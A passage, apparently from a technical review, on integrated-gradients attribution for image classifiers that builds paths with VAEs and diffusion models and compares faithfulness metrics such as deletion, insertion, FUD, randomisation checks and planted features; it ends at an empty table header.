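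This product can differ from conductance because an activation need not change at a constant rate along the line. Suppose a unit's activation is α² and the output is the square of the activation. Both rise from 0 to 1, but the average gradient is ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = ⅔, so the product gives the unit a score of ⅔, while conductance gives it 1, the full change in the output. The product is mainly used to rank connections, and researchers can check the ranking by replacing the activations on all but the top connections and seeing whether the model still performs the task.

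## Building the path with a generative model

Guided IG, Blur IG and Spectral Integrated Gradients use no information about what photographs usually look like. A generative model has learned this from a large collection of images, so several researchers have used one to produce the intermediate images, hoping that the classifier's gradients will be less arbitrary on them. The attributions then depend on the generative model as well as the classifier.

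### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder E, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the image from that code. During training, random noise is added to the encoder's output, and a penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. Nearby codes then decode to similar images, so a path method can change the code gradually and decode each version. The VAE in the image generator Stable Diffusion shrinks an image's width and height by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers at each position, so a 256 × 256 colour image goes from 196,608 values to 4,096.

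Developers train a diffusion model by adding varying amounts of Gaussian noise to images and training a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise, usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise each time. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2025) explains why coarse features emerge before fine ones. The series of partly denoised images can serve as a path from pure noise to a photograph.

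### Straight lines and shortest curves between codes

Researchers introduced Enhanced IG in 2020, with a study of gene splicing as the test case. For images, it encodes the baseline and the photograph, moves in a straight line between the two codes and decodes every point:

γ(α) = D(z′ + α(z − z′)), where z′ = E(x′) and z = E(x)

A straight line between two codes can produce a longer path than necessary between their images. Latitude and longitude, for example, are a two-number code for points on a globe. If two cities lie at 60° north on opposite sides of the pole, the straight line between their codes follows the 60th parallel for a distance of 1.57 times the globe's radius. The route over the pole is 1.05 times the radius.

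*FRInGe* (2026) describes the path in Manifold IG (2024) as a geodesic, or locally shortest curve, on a data manifold that a deep generative model has learned. It contrasts this with Geodesic IG, which measures distance using the Jacobian (table of partial derivatives) of the network being explained. The shortest curve in Geodesic IG therefore tends to avoid regions where the network's output changes sharply, whether or not the images there are realistic.

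The paths in Enhanced IG and Manifold IG do not depend on the classifier. Both methods did worse than ordinary integrated gradients in most of the DiffID comparisons by Kim, Lim and colleagues. However, the Manifold IG test used only two rounds of path optimisation with a very small step size, so the path may have changed little from its starting guess. The result is therefore weak evidence against shortest curves in general.

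### MA-GIG step by step

Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients (MA-GIG), from May 2026, takes Guided IG's rule of changing low-gradient features first and applies it to the latent code. Kim, Lim and colleagues use K = 200 steps and this algorithm:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph as z′ and z. Start at z′.
2. Decode the current code into an image.
3. Compute the classifier's gradient ∇f at that image, and use the chain rule to turn it into a gradient for the code, Jᵀ∇f. Here J contains the rate at which each decoded pixel changes with each number in the code.
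4. Select the 5% of the numbers in the code with the smallest absolute gradients.
5. Move each selected number a fraction η of the remaining distance to its value in z.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the code has moved K − 1 times.
7. Decode all of these codes, then put the real baseline at the start of the series and the real photograph at the end.
8. At each image except the last, multiply the classifier's gradient for each pixel by that pixel's change to the next image. Add up the results.

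Step 3 chooses the path using the gradient multiplied by Jᵀ. This multiplication removes any part of the gradient that points away from the images the decoder can produce, but step 8 uses the whole gradient to compute the attributions.

MA-GIG can make the intermediate images more realistic, but it doesn't remove the off-manifold part of the gradient from the attribution map. In the earlier example with two sensors, the readings u and v are always equal, and a decoder that has learned this produces both from a single number. For the model G = x + 10(u − v), the gradient with respect to that number is 10 − 10 = 0, as it is for F = x, so both models get the same path. But the attributions of 10 and −10 for u and v remain in the map for G.

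### Scores and ablations

Kim, Lim and colleagues tested MA-GIG on 500 photographs from ImageNet, 370 of pets and 500 of flowers. They used three convolutional networks, VGG16, ResNet18 and InceptionV1, all about a decade old, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers. The VAE came from MAR, an image generator trained on ImageNet. MA-GIG had the highest DiffID in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. The exception was VGG16 on pets, where IG2 scored 0.608 and MA-GIG 0.591. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, MA-GIG scored 0.267, Guided IG 0.253 and integrated gradients 0.154.

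Four of the methods in the comparison differ mainly in two choices, whether the path runs through pixels or codes and whether small gradients guide it. Averaging the nine DiffID scores for each gives:

| | Unguided | Guided by small gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Integrated gradients, 0.287 | Guided IG, 0.310 |
| Latent code | Enhanced IG, 0.276 | MA-GIG, 0.368 |

Moving from pixels to latent codes lowers the score slightly when the path is unguided. Guidance raises the score by 0.023 in pixel space and by 0.092 in latent space. The combination clearly helps, possibly because the images along the path are more realistic. Another possible reason is that guidance in latent space moves neighbouring pixels together, since each number in the code affects a whole patch of the image in all three colour channels. In pixel space, Guided IG can leave one pixel black while the pixel beside it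 reaches full brightness. Applying the same rule to wavelet coefficients, which also group pixels but involve no training, would help to separate the two explanations.

Kim, Lim and colleagues tested MA-GIG with four VAEs, using both linear interpolation between codes and spherical interpolation, which follows an arc. MA-GIG scored higher than Guided IG in 69 of the 72 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on ImageNet with ResNet18. Changing the fraction of the code selected at each step from 5% to 10% or 20% altered DiffID by no more than 0.02.

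A more accurate VAE didn't necessarily give a better map. For ImageNet and ResNet18, with spherical interpolation, the results were:

| VAE taken from | Reconstruction error (mean squared) | DiffID |
|---|---|---|
| MAR | 0.00337 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.00353 | 0.254 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.00275 | 0.264 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.00247 | 0.233 |

Kandinsky's VAE reconstructed the photographs most accurately but had the lowest DiffID score. Across all datasets and networks, Kim, Lim and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.41 between reconstruction error and DiffID. As printed, this means that larger errors went with better scores, although four VAEs are too few to establish a trend. The researchers suggest that the match between the VAE's training data and the task matters more than pixel-level accuracy.

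They also acknowledge that MA-GIG has lower insertion scores on ImageNet than Grad-CAM, I-GOS and iGOS++, which don't integrate along a path. Grad-CAM uses the gradients of a network's last convolutional layer, and the other two search directly for the image regions that most affect the prediction.

### How realistic the decoded images are

The theory behind MA-GIG assumes a perfect autoencoder, in which every code decodes to a realistic image and every realistic image has a code that reproduces it exactly. The VAEs in the tests are parts of larger image generators, whose design suggests that the first condition fails. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses a diffusion model to find a suitable code, which would be unnecessary if every code decoded to a realistic image.

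In tests on ImageNet with ResNet18, MA-GIG partly improved on Guided IG. Kim, Lim and colleagues checked whether the network's internal activations for each intermediate image fell within the neighbourhood of those for real photographs. The activations did so for 40% of the images with Guided IG and 57% with MA-GIG. Their Mahalanobis distance to a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the real activations barely changed, from 29.9 to 29.8. Like the earlier LPIPS comparison, these tests did not include the straight-line path.

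Kim, Lim and colleagues also averaged the network's confidence in the target class along each path. With ResNet18, the average was 0.051 for MA-GIG and 0.027 for Guided IG. They interpret MA-GIG's higher average as a sign of better alignment with the data, but both averages are very low. If confidence rose steadily from 0 to 0.8, it would average 0.4. An average near 0.05 implies that the network hardly recognises the object until near the end of the path.

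This fits another of their observations, that MA-GIG accumulates most of its attribution near the photograph. The algorithm restores the parts of the code with small gradients first, so the features that matter most to the classifier appear last, and the path has little or no saturated segment at high confidence. Because the method explains a probability p, the softmax factor p(1 − p) also suppresses gradients while p is near zero. Guided IG delays the rise in p in the same way. The cleaner maps may therefore be due as much to when p rises as to how the images along the path look.

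### Paths through a diffusion model

The method in *Denoising Diffusion Path*, DDPath for short, takes its intermediate images from a diffusion model that somebody has already trained. At each step, the model supplies a mean μ and a variance Σ, and DDPath draws the next image from the Gaussian distribution they define. A classifier guides the draw. In the usual form of classifier guidance, the mean becomes

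μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(c | x)

where p(c | x) is the guiding classifier's probability for class c and s sets the strength. The shift moves the image towards one that the classifier recognises more confidently.

Without changes, this procedure would generate some image of the class instead of the photograph being explained. DDPath therefore rescales the mean and variance along the path so that the samples centre on the photograph and the noise gradually shrinks. Reversing the schedule produced more scattered attribution maps. DDPath joins successive images with straight segments and computes attributions with the usual integral along them. Integrated gradients, Blur IG and Guided IG can all use paths built this way.

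*Denoising Diffusion Path* claims that its method satisfies the essential axioms. Completeness holds, as it does for any path from the baseline to the photograph. Symmetry is harder to satisfy on a single path, because random noise gives two interchangeable pixels different values at intermediate points, so they can receive different attributions.

The paper reports better insertion and deletion results on ImageNet than traditional path methods achieve. It also includes a pointing game on COCO photographs, which checks whether the highest-ranked pixel falls inside the labelled object. All three path methods did better with the diffusion path. But a diffusion path also reveals coarse structure before detail, as Blur IG does without a generative model, and averages over added noise, as SmoothGrad does. An improvement over the straight line doesn't show which of these features produced it.

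*DAM* (2024), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, integrates gradients along the diffusion sampling process. Diffusion Integrated Gradients (June 2026) learns a distribution over paths instead of constructing a single path. Averaging attributions over many paths preserves completeness if the paths share both endpoints, but it can't remove errors common to all the paths. Murphy and Shrestha point out that methods based on diffusion trajectories still evaluate the network at individual images and then average the attributions, so unfamiliar images can still contribute misleading gradients.

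### Noisy images and the classifier's training data

A diffusion model trains on images with every level of noise, whereas the classifier has usually trained on clean photographs. An intermediate image can therefore be typical for one network and unfamiliar to the other. In the standard formulation, a noisy image is

√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the photograph, ε is Gaussian static and a falls from 1 to 0 as noise increases. At a = 0.5, the photograph and the static each have a weight of 0.71. The denoiser has seen many such images, but a dimmed photograph is probably much closer to what the classifier knows. Gradual denoising solves the problem of unfamiliar images only towards the end of the path, unless the classifier has also trained on noise.

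*DAM* notes that the classifier may never have seen inputs like the noisiest samples, so its guidance may be biased. The paper's remedy is to train a second classifier that also receives the step number. This should improve the guidance, but the integral still uses gradients of the original classifier, which has had no such training.

One alternative would be to give the classifier the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image. If ε̂ is the predicted noise in a noisy image y, the estimate is (y − √(1 − a) · ε̂)/√a. Early estimates are blurry because the model can't yet recover the details, but they contain much less static. Autoencoder paths avoid static altogether, though Kim, Lim and colleagues acknowledge that some of their decoded images look like artefacts.

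### Guidance by the classifier being explained

If the guiding classifier is also the one being explained, it influences both the path and the attribution each pixel receives along it. This happens to a lesser degree in Guided IG and MA-GIG, where the network determines the order in which features appear. Classifier guidance also adds whatever raises the network's confidence, including features that aren't in the photograph.

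The formula for the shift shows how this affects the attributions. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. If all pixels have the same variance v, the shift moves pixel i by s·v·gᵢ/p, where gᵢ is the gradient of p for that pixel. Its credit for that movement is

gᵢ · (s·v·gᵢ/p) = s·v·gᵢ²/p

This is never negative and, as in IDGI, is proportional to the squared gradient. Guidance therefore creates positive credit wherever the classifier is sensitive, regardless of what the photograph shows.

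Later steps have to undo the detour, because the path must end at the photograph. This cancels the extra credit exactly in a linear model, but may not in a network that saturates. For example, with F = min(1, a + b), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), the straight line gives all the credit to the first feature, since the second is 0 at both ends. A guided path raises both features equally, since their gradients are equal, and reaches (0.6, 0.6). By then, the output has levelled off at 1 and each feature has 0.5 of the credit. The gradient is zero from there to (1, 0), so both features keep their 0.5, even though the second returns to 0.

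Guidance also tends to make confidence rise along the path. *Denoising Diffusion Path* presents a steady rise as natural behaviour that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad lack. But the guidance term pushes the images towards higher confidence, so the rise is not independent evidence that the path is good.

A separate guiding classifier would avoid the circularity, but the map would then depend on what that classifier has learned. Recomputing without guidance would show how much of the map comes from the guide.

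### The first and last jumps

An autoencoder path begins and ends at reconstructions of the baseline and the photograph. These differ from the real images because the decoder is imperfect, so D(E(x)) is not equal to x. Without a correction, the attributions account for the difference between the two reconstructions. MA-GIG puts the real images at the two ends of the path, which leaves a jump from the real baseline to the first decoded image and another from the last decoded image to the photograph.

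The reconstruction error gives a rough idea of the length of the final jump. For the VAE from MAR, the mean squared error of 0.00337 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.058 per value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the root mean square of the photograph's values is 0.5. Even if the code has reached its target exactly, the jump is then about 12% as long as the distance from a black image to the photograph, compared with 0.5% for each of 200 equal steps on the straight line.

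The code may not have reached its target either. Each of the 199 moves changes 5% of the numbers in the code, so each number moves about ten times on average. If η were 0.1, ten moves would leave a number with 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of its original distance to the target. Numbers with persistently large gradients move less often, and some may never move before the last jump. That jump would then include many of the changes that most affect the classifier's output.

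MA-GIG assigns credit for this jump using only the gradient at the last decoded image, not the gradient at the photograph. If the output changes sharply during the jump, a single gradient can't approximate that change accurately, and the completeness gap will probably be large.

Kim, Lim and colleagues found that the gap on ResNet18 was smaller than Guided IG's by 9.8% on ImageNet, 33.0% on pets and 30.9% on flowers. These are relative figures, so both gaps could still be large. Recording the share of F(x) − F(x′) that falls in the first and last jumps would be more informative. Adding steps between the last decoded image and the photograph would reduce the numerical error, but that part of the path would be a straight line in pixel space.

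The size of the last jump in a diffusion path depends on how much noise remains. Removing noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value covers about 10% of the distance from black to the same photograph. Fresh noise can also greatly lengthen the path. If each of 200 images had independent noise of that size, the random movement between neighbours would total about 28 times the straight-line distance. Much of the credit from this movement cancels if the gradient changes slowly, but not if it varies from one noisy image to the next.

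### What the generative model adds to the map

The generative model affects how credit is divided between features even if the endpoints are exact and nothing guides the path. Suppose the classifier is F = xy, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). One decoder turns a code t into (t, t²), so x is larger than y between the endpoints. The attribution of x is ∫₀¹ t² dt = ⅓ and that of y is ⅔. Another decoder produces (t², t), which swaps the two attributions although the classifier and endpoints are unchanged.

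Whether the generator's influence on the path is an objection depends on what the user wants to know. If realistic images reveal x before y, one could argue that following that order is a more sensible way to test the classifier. But the attributions then partly reflect the order in which a particular generator restores features. This dependence also makes implementation invariance less useful in practice, because two classifiers that compute the same function get identical maps only if the user keeps the same generative model and, for a random path, the same draws.

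The experiments show this dependence. On ImageNet with ResNet18, MA-GIG's DiffID ranged from 0.233 to 0.271 when only the VAE or the interpolation changed. The examples in *Denoising Diffusion Path* show finer detail in maps made with larger diffusion models. The larger models also work at higher resolution, so some of the added detail may come from the extra pixels. A better generator can make a map look more precise even when the classifier is unchanged.

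Kim, Lim and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that MA-GIG's maps come mainly from the decoder. They randomised the classifier's weights and measured how consistently the attributions changed, with higher scores indicating greater dependence on the weights. MA-GIG scored 0.625, compared with 0.308 for Guided IG, 0.073 for integrated gradients and 0.013 for Enhanced IG. This is good evidence that the classifier affects MA-GIG's maps, but the decoder could still have a large effect. Randomising the classifier changes both the gradients and the path in MA-GIG and Guided IG, but only the gradients in the other two methods, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

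A direct test would hold the classifier fixed and compare the attribution maps produced with several generators, pixel by pixel. Features that appear in every map are less likely to be artifacts of one generator, though the generators may still share biases, especially if they were trained on similar photographs.

In the flower results, MA-GIG highlighted watermarks on classes whose photographs often carry them, such as sunflower and sweet pea. This is encouraging because the classifier could plausibly have learned the watermarks as a shortcut. If erasing a watermark lowered the class score, that would confirm that the map reflects the classifier here.

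### Cost and unusual inputs

Kim, Lim and colleagues timed the methods on pet photographs with ResNet18 on Nvidia B200 processors. The averages for ten images were:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.97 |
| Guided IG | 2.17 |
| Enhanced IG | 2.27 |
| MA-GIG | 5.10 |
| Manifold IG | 46.5 |

MA-GIG has to run the decoder and backpropagate through it at every step. Like Guided IG, it must take its steps in order, whereas Enhanced IG can decode all its codes in parallel. Manifold IG spends most of its time searching for a short curve, even with only two rounds of optimisation.

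A diffusion path requires running the denoiser for each new intermediate image, and computing an extra classifier gradient if it uses guidance. Averaging over several paths multiplies this computation. Wang and Vastola found that a formula can replace the first 20% to 30% of the sampling steps without loss of image quality, which could reduce the computation. However, they studied image generation, so replacing these steps might still change the attributions.

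These figures exclude training the generator. Kim and colleagues cite as a reason to prefer their spectral path that it doesn't need separately trained models. Users can download a suitable VAE for ordinary photographs, but there may be no good equivalent for lung scans or satellite images. Kim, Lim and colleagues warn that a poorly matched VAE can make the attributions worse. Their tests on pets and flowers are only a limited check of this problem, because the VAEs had been trained on large collections of general photographs.

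Unusual inputs are a problem even in a familiar domain. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Noise Classifier* that a denoiser is poorly estimated far outside its training distribution, and that ordinary sampling inevitably passes through such regions. A photograph unlike anything the diffusion model has seen is likely to make this worse, and the intermediate images may drift towards something more common.

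Autoencoders can hide the detail that an investigator is looking for. If somebody alters a photograph imperceptibly so that a classifier mistakes a cat for a truck, a VAE may discard the alteration when it compresses the image. The classifier then labels the decoded images as a cat almost to the end of the path. The whole rise in the truck score would occur in the last jump, where MA-GIG uses the gradient at an image without the alteration, so the attribution map could miss the cause of the error completely.

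Comparing the classifier's outputs for the photograph and the reconstruction would catch this case and requires only one extra pass through each network. If the outputs differ substantially, the straight line or Guided IG is a safer choice for that image, because both build every intermediate image from the photograph's own pixel values.

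## Judging whether a cleaner attribution is more faithful

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows exactly which pixels a classifier used, so researchers can't compare an attribution map with a correct one. Instead, they use scores that should be good if the map is faithful. Each score depends on an assumption about how the network responds to edited images or which parts of an image it should use, and a method can score well because that assumption is wrong.

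### Deletion and insertion

To compute a deletion score, a program removes pixels from the photograph in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's confidence in the class as it goes. Removing a pixel means replacing it, for example with black or with the same pixel from a blurred copy of the image. The score is the area under the confidence curve. A lower score is better, because confidence should collapse early if the most important pixels are removed first. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

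An invented example shows how much the replacement matters. Divide a photograph into four equal regions. A, B and C contain an animal, and D is an empty corner. One map ranks the regions A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, A, B, C. Suppose that a black square in the corner makes the network favour another class, while a blurred one has no effect as long as part of the animal is still visible. In the other regions, black and blurred squares have the same effect. The confidence after each deletion is:

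| Order of deletion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (black or blurred) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| D, A, B, C (black) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D, A, B, C (blurred) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.51 |

Joining the first row's points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.31. The map that ranks the empty corner first scores better than the other with black squares but much worse with blurred ones.

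Insertion and deletion scores depend only on how an attribution ranks the pixels. In the earlier linear example, F = 3x₁ − 2x₂, IDGI gives x₂ the wrong sign, but both IDGI and integrated gradients rank x₁ first, so their scores are identical.

Deletion tests can also underrate a correct map when an image contains duplicate evidence. If a network can recognise a car from either headlight alone, a map that correctly ranks both headlights first doesn't improve its score until both have been removed. Insertion tests may also favour smooth maps, because a compact patch of an object is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels.

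### Information curves

The accuracy information curve and the softmax information curve also start from a blurred image and restore pixels in order of attribution. They plot the result against an estimate of how much information the partly restored image contains, instead of the number of pixels restored. This prevents a map from scoring higher merely because its top pixels lie on detailed edges, where a few pixels add a lot of information. The estimate can be based on the size of the compressed image file or, as in the tests by Myana and colleagues, on the structural similarity between the restored image and the original.

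The softmax version measures the network's confidence in the class, while the accuracy version measures the share of images it classifies correctly. Accuracy stays the same when confidence changes but the top class doesn't. If the network already recognises the blurred version of an image, that image also provides little evidence about the order of the pixels.

These curves can rank the same maps differently from insertion and deletion. On ResNet101, Myana and colleagues found that integrated gradients scored best of six methods on the accuracy information curve, at 0.684, but third on both insertion and deletion.

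### Overlap, stability and noise

Overlap with a labelled object measures faithfulness only if the network uses the whole object and nothing else. If a network recognises a bird by its head, which covers a fifth of the bird, a perfectly faithful map has an intersection over union of 0.2. If the network relies on a watermark in the corner instead, a faithful map scores zero.

Some overlap measures hardly distinguish between maps. Pixel accuracy, for example, is the share of pixels that a map correctly places inside or outside the object. On ResNet101, all six methods scored between 0.629 and 0.658. IDGI scored 0.632, although its intersection over union was only 0.021. A map that marks nothing gets every background pixel right, so its score equals the background's share of the image.

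Overlap can also improve while other scores get worse. The variant of ERIG that restores the sign of each gradient overlaps objects better than ERIG itself, but its deletion score on ResNet101 was worse (0.700 compared with 0.327). Myana and colleagues suggest that gradients on the object keep a consistent sign along the path, while those on the background change sign and cancel out. A background pixel can still affect the output at the photograph itself, which would explain the variant's worse deletion score.

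Stability and noise estimates do not test faithfulness directly either, because a uniform map does well on both. The noise filter that Myana and colleagues use can't distinguish a spike of real evidence from speckle. Suppose a network depends on a single pixel, so the correct map has one attribution of size h and zeros elsewhere. If that pixel is away from the border, the filter estimates a noise variance of about h²/N, where N is the number of pixels. It gives the same estimate for random speckle with the same total squared attribution.

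The Gini coefficient and entropy measure how concentrated a map is, but they depend only on the attribution values, so shuffling the map's pixels leaves both unchanged. They also rank methods differently, with IDGI the most concentrated by Gini coefficient on five of six networks and ERIG first by entropy on all six.

### Guided IG in four studies

Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. Guided IG is a good example. In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that it outperformed related methods in nearly every experiment. Myana and colleagues tested it again in 2026 on six ImageNet networks, with these results:

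| Network | Insertion: IG | Insertion: Guided IG | Accuracy curve: IG | Accuracy curve: Guided IG | Deletion: IG | Deletion: Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.381 | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.388 | 0.577 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.382 | 0.788 | 0.706 | 0.477 | 0.560 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.356 | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.467 | 0.563 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.493 | 0.815 | 0.683 | 0.649 | 0.795 |
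| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.552 | 0.874 | 0.805 | 0.726 | 0.841 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.851 | 0.721 | 0.679 | 0.784 |

Guided IG did worse than integrated gradients on deletion and the accuracy information curve for all six networks, and worse on insertion for four.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different networks and mostly different scores. The number of anchors can also change Guided IG's results. Each team was also promoting its own method, Guided IG in 2021 and its rival ERIG in 2026.

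The results also vary within the 2026 study, which tested five other networks on photographs of pets. Guided IG beat integrated gradients on insertion for three of them, on deletion for three and on the accuracy information curve for four. A user who saw only these results might well choose Guided IG.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, compared eleven attribution methods on ImageNet photographs, and Guided IG had the best deletion score. But in the tests by Myana and colleagues, Guided IG had the worst deletion score of six methods on five of the six networks.

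Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score puts three of the studies on nominally the same scale. Guided IG scored 0.118 higher than integrated gradients in Kim, Lim and colleagues' tests on ResNet18. It scored 0.008 lower in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and 0.202 lower in Myana and colleagues' tests on ResNet101. All three studies used ImageNet photographs, so the network and test details must account for much of the difference.

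ERIG's own scores are more consistent, but they don't separate it from IDGI. Averaging the 2026 results over the six ImageNet networks gives:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy curve (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.444 | 0.769 | 0.564 |
| Guided IG | 0.460 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Blur IG | 0.416 | 0.756 | 0.567 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.282 | 0.549 | 0.670 |
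| IDGI | 0.538 | 0.822 | 0.453 |
| ERIG | 0.562 | 0.818 | 0.455 |

ERIG beat integrated gradients in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Its scores were also within 0.03 of IDGI's in 17 of the 18, and the exception, insertion on MobileNetV4, accounts for most of its average lead over IDGI. Myana and colleagues note that the ranges for individual photographs overlap substantially, and on the pet photographs ERIG trailed IDGI slightly. Guided IG had lower insertion scores than integrated gradients on four of the six networks, but its large lead on MobileNetV4 gave it a higher average.

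### When the test images are unfamiliar

A deletion score is computed on images such as a half-deleted photograph with large black holes, which is unlike anything in the training set. If unfamiliar intermediate images cause attribution noise, the deletion score may be distorted for the same reason.

The earlier example with two sensors, G = x + 10(u − v), shows how this can happen. Integrated gradients gives u an attribution of 10, although only x affects the output on real data, where u and v are always equal. At the input (1, 1, 1), deleting u lowers the output from 1 to −9, while deleting x lowers it only to 0. The deletion test therefore supports the large attribution to u, because deleting u creates an input that never occurs in real data. This result is useful for predicting the effect of a failed sensor, but not for explaining the output on real data.

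In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed retraining as a solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, remove and retrain, has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each image's pixels with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure how far its accuracy falls.

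The new network has trained on the altered images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods, including integrated gradients, ranked pixels no better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two ways of combining attribution maps from noisy copies of an image, did better.

The test measures how much information about the class remains in the data, which can differ from what the original network used. If u and v are always equal and the original network uses only u, removing u doesn't reduce accuracy because the new network can learn to use v. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. A 2022 test called ROAD avoids retraining and makes holes harder to see by filling each pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours.

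### FUD and its rankings

Zhu and colleagues use a diffusion model to fill the holes. Their score, FUD, works as follows:

1. Keep a share of the highest-ranked pixels and replace the rest with random noise.
2. Use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to remove the noise in steps. After each step, restore the kept pixels to their original values.
3. For part of this process, push the image away from the original class, using the gradient of the network being explained. This is to stop the diffusion model from adding new evidence for the class.
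4. Record the network's confidence in the original class, then repeat with fewer pixels kept. A slower fall gives a higher FUD score.

The paper is inconsistent about when the push in step 3 applies. In the text, it starts only once the image is close to realistic, because the network's gradients are unreliable on very noisy images, but in the pseudocode it applies during the early, noisy steps. This difference could affect the scores.

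Zhu and colleagues used an out-of-distribution detector to check how realistic the images were. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the detector could not distinguish the test images from ordinary photographs. On ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.90 for insertion and deletion, 0.71 for ROAD and 0.69 for FUD. FUD's images are more realistic than half-black photographs, but they are still detectable and only slightly better than ROAD's on this measure. Scoring one map takes about four seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps.

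Changing how the holes are filled changed the ranking of the methods considerably. The table gives the positions of six of the eleven:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | FUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based IG | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Guided IG | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| LA | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| ISA | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Boundary-based IG follows a straight line from a nearby image that the network classifies differently. LA and ISA, two recent methods, also use such altered images. Across all eleven methods, insertion is almost uncorrelated with both FUD (rank correlation −0.02) and deletion (−0.05).

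Zhu and Jin helped develop LA, and Zhu led the work on ISA, so the new ranking does not favour their own attribution methods. That makes the result more credible, but it doesn't establish that FUD's ranking is correct.

FUD could favour speckled maps. If the kept pixels are scattered over the whole photograph, a diffusion model can rebuild much of the rest from them. When Zhu and colleagues removed half the pixels using an integrated gradients map, the rebuilt image had a structural similarity of 0.95 to the original, so the removal had destroyed little information. The model can rebuild far less from a compact patch. This might explain why the plain gradient, whose maps are usually very rough, ranks tenth by insertion but fifth by FUD. Comparing the FUD scores of a random ranking of single pixels and a random ranking of larger blocks would show how strong the effect is.

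Zhu and colleagues also report that confidence falls more smoothly under FUD. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, Kendall's τ (which is 1 when confidence falls at every step) rose from 0.22 to 0.69. A smooth curve is easier to interpret, but gradual filling could also produce one for an unfaithful map.

### Randomising the network

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a case in which they know part of the answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new maps with the original. The maps should change, because this removes what the network learned, but those from guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, barely did. They could therefore look convincing without depending much on the trained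 weights.

The results for integrated gradients were harder to interpret because its maps often still showed the outline of the object. In a reply the same year, Sundararajan and Ankur Taly traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis. The comparison ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels that matched the baseline, which get zero attribution from any network. Once they corrected for both, the maps of the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

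In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues argued that the test should not be used to rank methods. They showed that uninformative maps easily get high scores, because two samples of random noise are unrelated. Randomising only the later layers also leaves the earlier layers' strongest signals in place, so a faithful map should still somewhat resemble the original. A map that doesn't change fails the test, but among maps that do change, a larger change may only indicate more noise. MA-GIG's high score on this kind of test therefore does not show that its maps are more faithful than other methods' maps.

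### Planted features

In a stronger test, researchers train the network to use a feature they have chosen. They might add a small coloured square to some training images and set the labels so that only the square predicts the class. If the network then classifies new images accurately, it must be using the square, and a faithful map should mark the square.

A 16 × 16 square covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image, so a uniform map, which represents chance performance, would put 0.5% of its total attribution there. A map that puts 60% on the square contains real information, although attribution scattered elsewhere would still be noise.

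In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) altered datasets in this way and found failures in several common kinds of explanation. The 2024 backdoor benchmark also plants a known trigger, but in a network that otherwise works normally, so the trigger may not be the only thing the network uses.

Planted features are usually small, conspicuous and highly predictive, so a method that finds a coloured square may still miss a faint texture or a combination of features. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a bright square is unlikely to find something subtler in the same network.

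### FunnyBirds

Researchers can measure the effects of larger features using the artificial birds in FunnyBirds, because the software can produce the same bird without its beak or wings. Myana and colleagues tested six attribution methods on three networks. The benchmark scores each part by adding up the attributions inside its outline, including a narrow margin around the edge.

One test removes each part in turn and compares the drop in the class's logit with the part's score. Another explains two different classes for the same bird and checks whether credit moves to the parts that belong to each one. The first result below is a rank correlation, calculated from the published score, and the second is a success rate:

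| Network | Part ranking: IG | Part ranking: Guided IG | Part ranking: ERIG | Class change: IG | Class change: Guided IG | Class change: ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
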